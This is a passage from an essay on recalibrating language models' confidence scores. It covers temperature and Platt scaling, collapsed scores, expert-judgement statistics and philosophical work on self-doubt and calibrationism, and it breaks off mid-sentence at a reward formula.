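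None of the maps changes resolution. The sorting comes from the model, which put some answers at 0.95 and others at 0.60. Even so, the raw confidence had a Brier score of 0.2755, which is worse than the 0.2436 from putting 58% on every answer. The model did separate a better group of answers from a worse one, but its confidence levels were so far off that they outweighed the benefit of the sorting until they were corrected.

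The last two rows of the table show a model that gives 0.90 to every answer and is also right 58% of the time. Its log contains only one confidence level, so any sensible fit maps 0.90 to 0.58. The result is perfectly calibrated, but it is just the calibrator's base rate, the share of right answers in the log. The screen would still show 0.58 if the model had always given 0.99 or 0.30. The 58% is a fact about the model, since it measures how good the model is at these questions, but in the same way that a surgeon's success rate is a fact about the surgeon. A clerk can work out that rate from the files, and the surgeon may not know it.

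Real maps can come close to this. In the true-or-false experiment just described, a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion parameters had an ECE of 0.241 on the simple word problems, and Platt scaling cut this to 0.013, one of the best results in the study. The fitted slope was 0.022 and the shift was 0.83. These constants turn a raw confidence of 50% into 70%, and one of 99.99% into 74%. The model got 72.8% of the questions right. Nearly all of the displayed number therefore comes from the shift, which the engineers fitted to the model's record, and the model's raw confidence in a particular solution changes the number by a few points at most.

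### When temperature changes the order of questions

Temperature scaling keeps the order of the options within each question, but when there are more than two options, it can change which of two questions the model appears surer about. It doesn't change that ranking when the questions have two options or when the confidence is a single stated number. The claim that it never changes how confidence ranks a model's answers is therefore too broad, though people often make it. *Legitimate ground-truth-free metrics for deep uncertainty classification scoring* (2024), for example, makes it about inputs ranked by their softmax scores.

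A model might produce logits of 2.5, 0, 0 and 0 on one four-option question and 10, 9, 0 and 0 on another.

| | Top probability at T = 1 | Top probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First question: logits 2.5, 0, 0, 0 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Second question: logits 10, 9, 0, 0 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

The model's top probability is higher on the first question at T = 1 and on the second at T = 2, with the order switching at a temperature of about 1.37. This happens because the top probability depends on all the logits. It equals 1 ÷ (1 + S), where S is the sum of exp((zⱼ − z_top) ÷ T) over every option j except the top one. The first question has three weak rivals, while the second has one strong rival and two negligible ones. Raising the temperature increases the terms for all three weak rivals at once, so the top probability falls faster on the first question. With only two options, S has a single term,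 so the order depends only on the gap between the two logits, and dividing by T cannot change which question has the larger gap.

Some researchers have pointed out, often in an appendix, that temperature scaling can change how confidence ranks inputs. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example of three images that rank A, B, C at the original temperature, B, A, C at 0.3, and A, C, B at 3. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) shows that two questions can change order only if their sums S are equal at some temperature, and concludes that this affects a vanishingly small share of inputs. That conclusion seems too quick. Two questions are level at only one temperature, but they end up in a different order whenever that temperature lies between 1 and the fitted value. The number of such pairs depends on the model and the fit,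 so one has to measure it. *A Controlled Audit of Architectural Complexity in Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Organ Ultrasound Classification* (2026) sensibly reports how well the classifier's confidence selects answers both before and after scaling.

The exception matters less for ownership than it might seem. The temperature was fitted on other questions and is the same for both of these, so it can't contain evidence that the second answer is safer. Both rankings come from the model's logits. But the logits reflect more than one kind of doubt, such as a close contest between two options or a thin spread over many, and the fitted temperature affects how much each kind counts. So the information comes from the model, but the temperature partly determines how it is summarised.

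Other methods applied after training can change more than temperature scaling does. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, studied classifiers whose softmax confidence was much worse at picking out errors than their accuracy would suggest. They divided each input's logits by a measure of their overall size and used the largest result as the confidence score, which considerably improved the choice of which predictions to keep. They did not retrain the networks, so the improvement came from information already in the logits that softmax had used poorly. A recalibration map applied only to the top probability could not have recovered that information.

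### When the score has collapsed

Everything so far assumes that the raw score varies with something relevant, but after instruction tuning it may hardly vary. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, tested up to 20 open models on seven sets of mostly scientific questions, collecting 685,000 responses. Many of the instruction-tuned models put nearly all their probability on one answer letter, whatever the question. Müller and colleagues call this polarization and distinguish it from overconfidence, in which scores are too high on average but can still rank answers. Fully polarized scores are practically constant, and Müller and colleagues warn that temperature and Platt scaling can't recover information that the scores no longer contain.

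They also warn that a collapsed score can have a low ECE if it happens to lie near the model's average accuracy. This is the same problem as with the constant-confidence model, except that no calibrator is involved.

*From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* tested Qwen3-4B on GSMHard, a difficult set of math word problems. The model was right 70.1% of the time, and the ECE of its answer-token probabilities was 0.298. Accuracy and ECE add up to almost exactly one, which means the model gave practically every answer a probability of 100%. It did the same on the two easier sets. A fitted temperature of 4.48 lowered the ECE on GSMHard to 0.131, and isotonic regression lowered it to 0.077.

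A recalibration map can separate scores that all look like 100% if they still differ in later decimals. Probabilities of 0.9999 and 0.999999 both round to 100%, but their log-odds are 9.2 and 13.8. If each is treated as a single confidence score, dividing the log-odds by 4.48 turns them into 89% and 96%. If the model tends to be right more often at the second value, the map has made a real difference visible. If it doesn't, or if the probabilities have become identical, the map can only pull the scores towards the base rate.

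*On Calibration of Modern Language Models*, an ICML 2026 paper whose abstract closely matches that of *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, reports that post-hoc calibration "can recover useful signals from poorly calibrated estimators". This more hopeful finding is compatible with Müller and colleagues' warning, because a poorly calibrated score may still have resolution, unlike a collapsed one. A fall in the ECE doesn't show which kind of score an engineer has, because the ECE also falls when a map replaces a worthless score with the average accuracy. To find out whether there was a signal, one has to look at resolution or AUROC, which a strictly increasing map of the score doesn't change.

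A model may still have the information after its score has collapsed. Müller and colleagues found that the share of ten sampled responses that reached the same answer was still well calibrated in the models whose letter probabilities had collapsed. In the mathematical experiments, token probabilities averaged over the whole solution also gradually diverged between right and wrong answers as the text went on, even though the final answer's own tokens were saturated. Engineers who want this information have to compute a different score, because recalibrating the old one cannot recover it.

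Further training is another way to change what a score contains. In *Adapting Language Models to Produce Good Class Probabilities for Classification Tasks*, Estienne et al. fine-tuned models on small amounts of data. This greatly improved the models' decisions but left their probabilities poor, which the researchers attribute to overfitting. Adding a post-hoc calibration step improved both the decisions and the probabilities. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so any resulting improvement in sorting belongs to the model, but setting the level of confidence still required the checked answers.

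### Is the scale only a convention?

On this evidence, the model determines which answers rank as safer or riskier after recalibration, apart from the ties that isotonic regression creates and occasional reversals. The level of confidence comes from the record of right and wrong answers that the engineers collected. Under the four criteria, the doctor's 70% can therefore meet the information criterion but not the scale criterion.

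Someone who wants to attribute the recalibrated confidence entirely to the model could reply that the scale is only a convention. Converting 35 °C to 95 °F adds no information about the weather. A strictly increasing map is reversible in the same way, so anyone who has the fitted constants can work back from 70% to the model's 95%. On this view, the calibrator has only changed the units.

Unlike 35 °C and 95 °F, which can both be correct, 95% and 70% are conflicting claims about how often such answers are right. Someone who stakes £3 to win £1 on the answer should expect to gain 80p if the chance is 95%, and to lose 20p if it is 70%. Probabilities also can't be rescaled as freely as degrees, because the probabilities of a claim and its denial must add up to one.

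These maps also lack the fixed constants of a unit conversion. In the study of small models, the best temperature for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.97 on the science questions and 8.94 on TruthfulQA. For Gemma3-4B, it was 3.24 and 57.8. Some of this spread is probably noise, because each fit had 200 questions and many of the scores could barely rank answers. But the mathematical experiments had larger calibration sets, and their maps also depended on the questions and the model. Llama-3.1-8B was right on 82% of the questions in GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics problems, and on 35% in GSMHard. An isotonic map fitted on the easier set lowered the ECE on the harder one by 0.209, but a map fitted on the harder set raised the ECE on the easier one by 0.189. A Platt-type map fitted to Qwen3-4B raised the ECE by 0.658 when used on Llama's answers to the easier questions. The fitted maps reflect how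 hard the questions were for the model they were fitted to.

Recalibrating a model's confidence is like marking the scale on a thermometer. A glassmaker sets the marks using ice and boiling water, and we still call the result the thermometer's reading. This comparison is good enough for a doctor who only wants to know how often answers with a given confidence are right. But a model's own uncertainty, unlike a thermometer's reading, is supposed to be something like an opinion. A model may also need recalibrating when it is used on different kinds of questions, while a thermometer can be moved to another room without new marks.

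A stronger version of the reply is that the model's "95%" may simply mean what people mean by "70%", just as a friend's "I'll definitely come" may mean "probably" to anyone who knows him. The calibrator would then be translating the model's report. We could check our translation of the friend's words by seeing whether he buys a ticket in advance or makes other plans for the evening. For the model, we would need to see what it does after writing "95%", such as whether it looks the dose up or takes a bet that is worth taking at 95% but not at 70%. The hospital's log doesn't contain this evidence, because it records only what the model stated and whether the answers were right.

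## Is a recalibrated number a corrected report or an observer's opinion?

The idea that a model's "95%" might mean "70%" has a precedent in the statistics of expert judgement. Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1978), in *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments*, described a weather forecaster who forecasts a two-thirds chance of rain on many days, though it rains on only half of them. They thought his forecasts could still be useful if one remembered that "his 2/3 actually means 1/2".

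This advice can be read in two ways. The forecaster may privately think the chance of rain is one half but express it badly. Or he may really think it is two thirds, and people who know his record should think it is one half. Lindley and colleagues worked out a method for each case.

### Two ways to use an expert's numbers

Their model has a subject, who states probabilities, and an investigator, who works with them. They assume that a set of "true" probabilities underlies the stated ones. These true probabilities obey the laws of probability, but nobody can observe them. The subject's statements are imperfect measurements of them, like a surveyor's readings of real distances.

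In the internal approach, the investigator estimates the subject's true probabilities from the stated ones. In the external approach, he treats the statements as evidence about the world and forms his own probability.

Estimating the forecaster's internal probability and estimating the chance of rain can move the same stated number in opposite directions. Suppose an investigator initially gives rain a 50% chance. He expects the forecaster's true log-odds to average 1 before rain and −1 before a dry day, with a standard deviation of 1, and the stated log-odds to add a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The forecaster then states 82%. The investigator estimates the forecaster's internal probability at 80%, because error probably raised such a high number somewhat. His own probability of rain is 92%, because this forecaster rarely gives so high a figure before a dry day. A more extreme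 case is a forecaster who always gives 60% before rain and 40% before a dry day. An investigator who knows this and hears 60% can be certain of rain, though the forecaster isn't.

Lindley and colleagues also show when the two approaches agree. After hearing the stated probability q, the investigator's probability is an average of the probabilities he would have if he knew the true probability π, weighted by how likely each value of π is given q. If he would adopt π on learning it, this average equals the internal estimate. The argument assumes that q adds no information about the event once π is known.

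### The calibrator as an investigator

The hospital's calibrator works like the external approach. An engineer fits it to pairs of stated confidences and outcomes, which show how often answers marked 95% are right, whatever produced the 95%. In the forecaster example, the investigator's formula even has the same form as Platt scaling, with this slope a and shift b:

a = (m₁ − m₀) ÷ (σ² + τ²)

b = prior log-odds − (m₁² − m₀²) ÷ (2 × (σ² + τ²))

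Here m₁ and m₀ are the averages of the forecaster's true log-odds when the event happens and when it doesn't, τ² is their variance around those averages, and σ² is the variance of the reporting error. With the numbers above, a is 1.6 and b is 0, so stated log-odds of 1.5 become 2.4, which is 92%. The shift b contains the investigator's opinion before he heard the forecast. In a calibrator, the share of right answers in the log takes the place of that opinion. The DeepSeek model whose displayed confidence came almost entirely from the shift was like an expert whose forecast the investigator largely ignored.

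The external approach doesn't assume that the subject believes anything, and its formula would work equally well for a barometer. If we read the doctor's 70% as a corrected report, we have to assume that the model has a credence and that this credence is calibrated, so that only the reporting is wrong. We can't test these assumptions with the hospital's log.

Even if the assumption holds, the 70% is an average. Suppose the model had a credence of 90% in half the answers marked 95% and a credence of 50% in the other half, and that both credences were accurate. Then 70% of the answers would be right, so the screen would show 70%, although the model was not 70% sure of any of them.

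The reporting errors would also have to be large. With the numbers in the forecaster example, the internal approach lowers a stated 95% only to about 93%. For random error alone to bring it down to 70%, the error's standard deviation would have to be about 2.3 instead of 0.5. A credence of 50% could then easily be reported as 1% or 99%. A steady upward bias, perhaps from post-training, is a more plausible explanation. But a model that habitually writes high numbers after certain kinds of question would break the assumption that q carries no further information. Its numbers could then help predict which answers are right without reflecting any credence.

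### Why no universal curve can correct coherent probabilities

Kadane and Fischhoff (2013), in *A cautionary note on global recalibration*, proved a result that limits what a recalibration map can do. They framed it for a person who corrects her own probabilities, but the arithmetic is the same when an engineer does it. Suppose that a curve f replaces every probability p with f(p). They make four assumptions:

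- The new number depends only on the old number, whatever the claim.
- The old numbers obey the laws of probability.
- The new numbers obey them too.
- There are n events, exactly one of which will happen, that the person considers equally likely.

The last assumption is mild. It holds for every n if the person accepts a continuous distribution for at least one quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature at noon, because one can divide that distribution into n equally probable intervals.

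Under these assumptions the curve changes nothing. On a fair wheel with 100 numbers, for example, each number has a probability of 0.01, which the curve replaces with f(0.01). The new probabilities must add up to one, so 100 × f(0.01) = 1 and f(0.01) = 0.01. The claim that the wheel will stop somewhere from 1 to 95 has an old probability of 0.95, so its new one is f(0.95). This must equal the sum of the new probabilities for the 95 separate numbers, which is 95 × 0.01 = 0.95. So f(0.95) = 0.95, and a curve that turns 0.95 into 0.70 must break one of the assumptions.

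The same steps with n events, k of which make the claim true, give f(k/n) = k/n for every fraction. The curve can never fall, because adding more ways for a claim to be true can't make it less probable. Any other probability lies between fractions arbitrarily close to it, so the curve must leave it unchanged too.

Kadane and Fischhoff offer the option of dropping the assumption that the original numbers were probabilities. They may have been "just numeric responses elicited on probability-like scales", which a recalibration curve could improve. Few calibration studies check whether people's numbers are consistent enough to count as probabilities.

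They doubt that even this would justify a simple rule such as "treat 95% as 70%", because the numbers people give depend on the scale offered and the difficulty of the test. People choosing between two answers tend to be overconfident on hard tests, where they get about 60% right, and underconfident on easier ones, where they get about 80% right, perhaps because they expect to get about 70% right on any test. A curve fitted to the hard test would lower their confidence on the easy one, where it is already too low. The isotonic map that helped on hard mathematical problems but hurt on easier ones failed in much the same way.

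If a model's stated confidences are coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability, a single curve that changes them can't recover a second coherent set of credences. The internal reading of such a curve therefore requires the model's raw numbers to be incoherent. An external investigator has more freedom because he has a prior opinion about each claim and can respond differently to the same 95%. For example, if someone gives 95% to the wheel stopping on a number from 1 to 95, the investigator leaves it at 95%.

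### Scaling answers separately or together

Temperature scaling can make consistent probabilities inconsistent when it is applied to each one separately. Suppose that exactly one of the diagnoses A, B and C is right and a model gives each a probability of 1/3. If an engineer scales each probability with T = 2, its log-odds halve from −0.693 to −0.347, which gives a new probability of 0.414. The new probabilities add up to 1.243. Someone who treated them as fair prices for tickets that each pay £1 if the diagnosis is right would spend £1.24 on all three and get back £1.

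Softmax with T = 2 leaves A, B and C at 1/3 each, so they still sum to one and "A or B" gets 0.667. If the question offers only two options, "A or B" and "C", the model gives them 2/3 and 1/3. The same softmax takes the square roots, 0.816 and 0.577, and divides each by their sum, which gives "A or B" 0.586 and C 0.414.

| | Before scaling | One by one, T = 2 | Softmax over A, B, C, T = 2 | Softmax over "A or B" and C, T = 2 |
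|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 0.667 | 0.828 (sum of two) | 0.667 | 0.586 |
| C | 0.333 | 0.414 | 0.333 | 0.414 |
| Total | 1 | 1.243 | 1 | 1 |

The theorem does not apply to softmax because the new number for C depends on the other options as well as on C's old number. A temperature above 1 pulls the probabilities towards an even split, and that split depends on how many options the question's writer lists, even though the patient's symptoms are the same in both versions of the question.

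With free-form answers, how probability is grouped can depend on wording alone. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are the same diagnosis, but a model gives each phrase its own probability. Scaling the two probabilities and then adding them gives a different total from adding them and then scaling.

Han and Budescu (2022), in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*, met a similar problem with economists' probabilities for ranges of inflation. Recalibrating each range separately would have needed an extra step to make the total one. They instead recalibrated the cumulative probabilities, the chances that inflation would fall below each boundary. This keeps the total at one, but the result depends on whether the probabilities are added up from the lowest range or the highest. With three ranges at 1/3 each and an exponent of 0.5, the counterpart of T = 2, their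 formula gives 0.33, 0.17 and 0.50 from the lowest range to the highest. Adding up from the highest would swap the 0.33 and the 0.50.

### When the score covers one claim

The doctor's screen shows only the chance that the chosen answer is right. The theorem doesn't apply here, because the calibrator adjusts one claim per question and assigns the remaining probability to "wrong". Kadane and Fischhoff describe a similar exception for a forecaster who predicts rain too often. She can lower an 80% chance of rain to 70% and raise the 20% chance of no rain to 30%, because her adjustment depends on the event as well as the number, but she can't change every 80% to 70% regardless of the event.

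A map that is harmless for one claim can still give inconsistent probabilities for a claim and its denial. The Platt map that turned 95% into 70% and 60% into 40% also turns 40% into 31%. If an answer starts at 60% and its denial at 40%, their recalibrated probabilities would add up to only 71%.

The calibrated score can be consistent, but only because it covers so little. A person who is 70% sure of drug B usually has some view, however vague, of how the other 30% divides among A, C and D. The screen shows no such division. Further questions can also bring the conflict back. If the doctor asks whether the right drug is "B or C", and a second calibrator, fitted to yes-or-no questions, shows 65%, the system gives "B or C" a lower chance than B alone. The number on the screen is a good estimate of how often certain answers are right, but it isn't part of a set of beliefs about drugs.

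### Recalibrating human experts

Risk analysts also correct human experts after the fact. Clemen and Lichtendahl (2002), in *Debiasing Expert Overconfidence*, used data from a space debris study in which seven experts estimated how many radar-tracked objects had gone into orbit in each of 26 years. For each year, an expert gave a middle estimate and a range that should have contained the true number 90% of the time. One expert's ranges missed 18 times, when they should have missed two or three times. Clemen and Lichtendahl used his record to estimate one multiplier for his middle value and two for the widths of his range below and above it. For the next year, he gave a middle value of 712 and a range of 572 to 865. Recalibration changed the middle value to 335 and the range to 2 to 1,490.

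It would be strange to say that the expert had believed there were 335 objects all along, when his own middle value was 712, though the word "debiasing" suggests that the analysts recovered what he really thought. The analysts also applied the method to an imaginary new expert with no record, using the seven others to estimate that person's likely errors. An estimate of 450, with a range of 400 to 500, became 417, with a range of 38 to 1,202. Because the whole adjustment came from other people's mistakes, the result can hardly be a report of what the new expert believes.

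Han and Budescu treat recalibration as something that users of forecasts, or intermediaries, do without involving the forecaster. They studied predictions of inflation, growth and unemployment that 99 experts gave the European Central Bank between 2001 and 2017. Fitting the recalibrating exponent to forecasts whose outcomes were already known improved accuracy greatly. The practical test was to use exponents fitted to earlier rounds. These improved the Brier score for current-year inflation from 0.090 to 0.061, but worsened it for the year after next from 0.275 to 0.365. Results for growth and unemployment were similar. If the exponent corrected only how the experts put their beliefs into numbers, one would expect it to carry over better. It probably also reflects how predictable the economy was in the years used for fitting.

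The statistician Leonard Savage objected to such corrections. He warned that if an expert suspects you of tempering his judgements, you and he may be "on the escalator to perdition", presumably because he will shade his numbers to offset your correction and you will then correct further. Clemen and Lichtendahl admit they have no strong answer, though they believe most experts would prefer to be calibrated. A model with fixed weights doesn't learn from the corrections, so the objection applies to it only if its developers train it further on the corrected numbers.

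### Calibrated for whom?

The external approach also makes calibration depend on who receives the report. In *Calibration and the Expert Problem*, French (1986) asked whether a decision maker who consults an expert about a single event should care if the expert is well calibrated. He suggested that one can't usefully define calibration independently of the decision maker. In *Calibration and the Aggregation of Probabilities*, Clemen (1986) criticised a rule that multiplies the decision maker's probability by the expert's, because it ignores any overlap in what the two know. He argued that the decision maker has to calibrate the expert's information, and that to do this properly she has to consider the overlap.

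Suppose two doctors see "B, 70%". One knows nothing else about the case and adopts the 70%. The other has a blood result that is three times as likely if B is the wrong drug as if it is the right one. If the model didn't see that result, she should change the odds from 7 to 3 in favour of B to 9 to 7 against it, which makes B 44% likely. If the model had already taken the result into account, she would be counting it twice. The display is calibrated on the hospital's log whether or not the model used the blood result.

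DeGroot's *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion* (1987) already applied this view to machines, comparing "experts or expert systems" within one framework. *Calibration is sometimes sufficient for trusting predictions* (2024) points out that people often expect a human expert to know things the model doesn't, since otherwise they could automate the decision. The essay adds that developers in fields like medicine often check calibration before the expert starts using the model, and at most occasionally afterwards.

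On the external reading, the 70% is the opinion someone should hold if they know only the log and the model's stated 95%. Perhaps nobody in the hospital is in that position. The number becomes a real person's credence only when someone like the first doctor adopts it.

### Evidence for each reading

On the internal reading, the recalibrated 70% would count as the model's own uncertainty. If it is a good estimate of the model's credence, then the model set the level of confidence and the calibrator only corrected a bad report. On the external reading, the observer sets that level using information from the model.

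A recalibrated number can be partly a corrected report and partly an observer's opinion. Suppose a model's credence in an answer is 85%, but it writes 95%, and the answers it marks 95% are right 70% of the time. The calibrator lowers the number by 25 points. Ten of those points correct the report and 15 correct the model's opinion, but a log of stated confidence and outcomes gives only the total.

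One kind of evidence comes from asking about linked claims. Lindley and colleagues give the example of a man who estimated his chances of dying from each of five kinds of cause. His numbers added up to 0.83 instead of 1, so they added 0.034 to each, without consulting any death statistics. A correction that uses only the subject's own answers and the laws of probability can reasonably be called a corrected report. Engineers could try the same test on a model. Suppose it stated 60% for each of three rival diagnoses, and a map fitted to the log turned each 60% into about 33%. If the map also made other sets of rival claims add up to one, that would support the internal reading. If the raw numbers already added up, with 95% for B and 5% for all its rivals, however one asked, the theorem would count against that reading. The model's numbers would then look like consistent but mistaken beliefs,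 and the recalibrated 70% like an observer's opinion.

There is some evidence that the raw numbers are inconsistent. Models rated the same answer higher when it appeared as their own than when a user suggested it, so their ratings aren't simply probabilities that a claim is true. This is compatible with the internal reading but doesn't show that the ratings reflect a steady credence. Lindley and colleagues assumed that people have such a credence, but only "in some sense".

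Fitted maps change with the subject matter, which favours the external reading. If "95%" were just the model's way of saying "70%", the translation should hold for both science questions and common misconceptions. But in the study of small models, the best temperature for a single model could differ widely between the two, even if some of that difference was noise. A translation might still reasonably depend on context, since people use words like "certain" more loosely in some settings than in others. But a context-dependent translation would need support beyond the model's accuracy in each context, because an external observer would adjust to that accuracy anyway.

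The model's choices could provide this support. Smolin and Wilder found that the strongest models' decisions closely track their stated probabilities, which suggests that those models' stated numbers are near their credences. But the measure they used mainly shows whether the two put cases in the same order, and they could do so even if the model's credence were 70% whenever it stated 95%. The bet of £3 to win £1 can test the level, because it is worth taking at 95% but not at 70%. If a model regularly refused the bet on answers it had marked 95%, but accepted it on other claims that it had good reason to think 95% likely, the refusals would be strong evidence that the 70% was its own credence.

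## Does it matter whether the model makes the correction itself?

Maya, a radiologist, feels 95% sure that a shadow on a scan is a harmless cyst. She has logged her readings for years, and she was right about 70% of the shadows she felt that sure about. She remembers this and settles on 70%. The hospital's calibrator does the same arithmetic on the same kind of log, but nobody would doubt that Maya's 70% is her own opinion. She orders a second scan because of it and gives that figure to a colleague who asks. In Lindley and colleagues' terms, she is both the subject and the investigator.

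So a number can be based on an outside record and still be someone's own. It may matter who applies the record. Engineers can correct a language model's confidence in ways that bring the model closer to Maya's position or keep it further away.

### A rule for doubting oneself

Roush, in *Second Guessing*, works out what people in Maya's position ought to believe. Her example is an eyewitness who is 95% sure that John is the murderer and then learns that confident eyewitnesses tend to be overconfident. The witness has learned nothing new about the crime, only something about witnesses like himself. Roush's rule tells him to move to what he believes his reliability to be at that level of confidence:

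new credence in q = objective probability of q, given that I believe q to degree n

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* calls this probability, worked out for every n, a calibration curve. Maya's curve has the value 0.70 at a confidence of 0.95.

The argument for the rule starts from two of Maya's beliefs, that she is 95% sure of the cyst and that when she is 95% sure, the objective probability of a cyst is 70%. Together these commit her to an objective probability of 70% for this cyst. David Lewis's Principal Principle says that one's credence should match what one takes the objective probability to be, so her credence should be 70%. Many philosophers had accepted a principle of self-respect, which says that conditional on your credence in a claim being 95%, it should be 95%. Roush accepts this for people who know nothing else relevant, since merely noticing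 that she feels sure gives Maya no reason to change her mind. But Roush denies that it holds regardless of what else Maya knows.

The rule can also raise the confidence of people who are too cautious. If Maya is unsure about her own curve, she can take a weighted average. For example, if she thinks there is an 80% chance that the right value is 0.70 and a 20% chance that it is 0.95, she should settle on 0.75. Because a curve belongs to one person and one claim, the rule doesn't require the single curve for all claims that Kadane and Fischhoff ruled out.

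It does limit what Maya can have believed before she opened the log. Call A the claim that she is 95% sure and that such readings are right 70% of the time. Her credence in the cyst has to be an average of her credences given A and given not-A, and the second can't exceed 1:

0.95 ≤ P(A) × 0.70 + (1 − P(A)) × 1, so P(A) ≤ 1/6

The record must therefore have been new information to her. When the next scan gives her the same feeling, she already knows the record, and if she follows the rule, her credence is 70% from the start. The 95% is now just a feeling that she has learned to interpret. A model behind an outside calibrator never reaches this stage, because it receives no information about the log.

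### Schoenfield's dilemma

Roush's rule resembles the philosophical view called calibrationism, which says that your credence should match how reliable you can expect to be. *A Dilemma for Calibrationism* (Schoenfield, 2015) discusses a pilot flying to Hawaii who calculates from her instruments that she has enough fuel. Ground control then warns her that she may have hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs reasoning, and that pilots who do such calculations at that altitude get them right only half the time. Many people think that her credence should drop to 50%, even if her calculations were correct.

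To get this result, calibrationists need a second rule, which is that the pilot must estimate her reliability without relying on the reasoning in question. Otherwise she could argue that she has enough fuel, that she concluded she does, and that this must therefore be one of the times she got it right. Language models may be prone to the same mistake, because they rate answers higher when the answers appear as their own.

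The dilemma is which claim should get the credence. Suppose pilots in her state are right 60% of the time, and she has made a mistake because the instruments show too little fuel. She could put 60% on her conclusion that she has enough fuel, or 60% on what her evidence supports, that she will run out.

Schoenfield thinks the first version makes it too easy to be rational. Someone who sees a coin land heads 100 times and feels sure that the next toss will be tails has committed a fallacy. But if she has an excellent record of simple reasoning about coins, her confidence is rational on this version. Calibrationists could instead say that matching one's reliability is necessary for rationality but not sufficient. Then people who have reasoned badly would have no rational credence available, even after an oracle told them about their mistake.

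The second version avoids this but gives strange advice. Suppose a father is 80% sure that his child will win a dance competition, and learns that his credences about his children are always 20 points too high. He infers that his evidence supports 60%, but the second version requires him to go 20 points below what his evidence supports, to 40%. It also no longer fits the best reason for calibrating, that we should treat ourselves as we treat thermometers. If a thermometer is right half the time, we give a 50% chance to the temperature it shows, not to the actual temperature.

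The hospital's calibrator follows the first version. It puts 70% on drug B because the model answered B with 95%, whether or not the patient's symptoms favour B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Anton and Ana, who draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence, Anton by reasoning well and Ana by reasoning badly. Both learn that people in their condition are right 60% of the time, and a calibrator fitted to that record would give each of them 60%. Recalibration can make confidence levels reliable without repairing the reasoning behind an answer.

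Schoenfield's tentative solution is to treat calibrating as a principle about what step of reasoning to take next, rather than about which beliefs the evidence supports. Schoenfield thinks that people use principles of reasoning to guide their own thinking, and mostly use principles about evidence to evaluate people from the outside. On this view, it matters who takes the step. Maya moves from her feeling to 70% herself, but when an outside map corrects a model's confidence, software outside the model takes that step.

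### The conflict with Bayesian updating

Calibrationism also seems to conflict with the standard Bayesian rule for learning, under which your credence after getting some evidence should equal your earlier credence on the supposition that you would get it. The evening before her flight, the pilot is 99% sure that she will have enough fuel if her instruments show certain readings. Supposing that she will also be short of oxygen doesn't change this, because hypoxia doesn't burn fuel and she is thinking clearly now. When she gets both the readings and the warning in the air, the Bayesian rule implies that she should still be 99% sure, while calibrationism implies that she should be only 50% sure.

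One proposed repair uses the pilot's knowledge of what time it is. In the evening the warning is about her reasoning the next day, but in the air it is about the reasoning she is doing now. If in the evening she imagines herself already in the air with the readings and the warning, she can assign the lower credence in advance, and updating then leads her to it. Philosophers disagree about whether this way of updating maximises expected accuracy, as the ordinary rule does in simpler cases. Roush keeps the Bayesian rule but includes facts about one's own reliability among the things one learns, and drops the assumption that rational people know their own credences perfectly. She points out that what a person believes is an empirical matter, like the number of people with swine flu.

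This trouble comes from evidence about the reasoner. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, someone on the ground who did the same calculations from the same readings would have no reason to doubt them. The hospital's log is also evidence of this kind, because it is about one model's answers. A model would have to treat the log as information about itself to take account of it as Maya does.

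### A calibrator made from the model's ancestor

Most external recalibration methods need checked answers. In *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) fitted a temperature without them, using the fact that a model is usually better calibrated before post-training than after it. They gave unlabelled multiple-choice questions to a post-trained model and its pre-trained ancestor, then chose the temperature that brought the post-trained model's probabilities closest to the ancestor's.

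They left out the questions on which the two models chose different answers, because the ancestor's confidence on those questions is about its own answer. Suppose the models disagree on 20% of the questions, and on these the ancestor is right 30% of the time and the tuned model 50%. Even a perfect copy of the ancestor's confidence would then be 20 points too low on those questions, or 4 points over the whole set. Including these questions would also make the temperature fit worse, because if the ancestor gives the tuned model's answer less than an even share of the probability, such as under 25% with four options, the best temperature for that question is infinite.

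On a test of 57 subjects, this method lowered the ECE of Gemma-3-12B-Instruct from 23.7% to 8.6%. Temperature scaling reached 9.7%, though it had few checked answers per subject.

This method can work without the model's own pre-trained version, so its success doesn't show that it restores the uncertainty the model had before post-training taught it to sound sure. Luo and colleagues calibrated GPT-4o, whose pre-trained version is not public, with small pre-trained models from other companies. On medical questions, its ECE fell from 21.2% to 8.0% with Llama-3-8B, 7.8% with Qwen2.5-7B and 7.0% with Gemma-3-12B, which was the best calibrated of the three. The temperature therefore probably reflects how hard the questions are for a competent language model, not GPT-4o's own uncertainty. A colleague who had seen the same scans could make the same kind of correction for Maya. A model's own pre-trained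 version might still provide more information than an equally capable unrelated model about which particular questions are hard for it, but a single temperature for a whole set of questions can't capture that information.

### A track record in the prompt

Engineers could also give the model a record of its past accuracy and let it make the correction. They might state in the prompt that 70% of the answers the model marked 95% were right. This is the machine case closest to Roush's rule. The model would have to register how sure it was, find the matching figure in the record and adopt that figure as its confidence.

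If the model then writes "70%", that proves little, because it could simply subtract 25 points from the number it was going to write, without its doubts playing any part. A better experiment would vary the record in the prompt. If the prompt falsely says that only 40% of such answers were right, a model that has taken this in should look things up or decline more often, as well as write a lower number. If the prompt says that the record belongs to a different model, its confidence should hardly move, because another model's record is little evidence of its own accuracy.

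The record has to come from checked answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a doctor who has evidence that he is unreliable but scores his past decisions by how confident he was in them, gets an excellent record, and concludes that he is reliable after all. A model that graded its own answers could fool itself in the same way. Maya depended on biopsies for the same reason, so getting its confidence level from outside results can't count against a model. The scale criterion should be whether the model itself now sets the level for each new answer.

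### Training the model to state better numbers

Training changes the model, so the correction no longer needs a record or a map when the model is in use. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce responses like those that earned a high reward. The model reasoned about a factual question, answered it and stated a confidence p. It then earned 2p − p² if the answer was right and −p² if it was wrong. If the chance of being right is q, the average reward is

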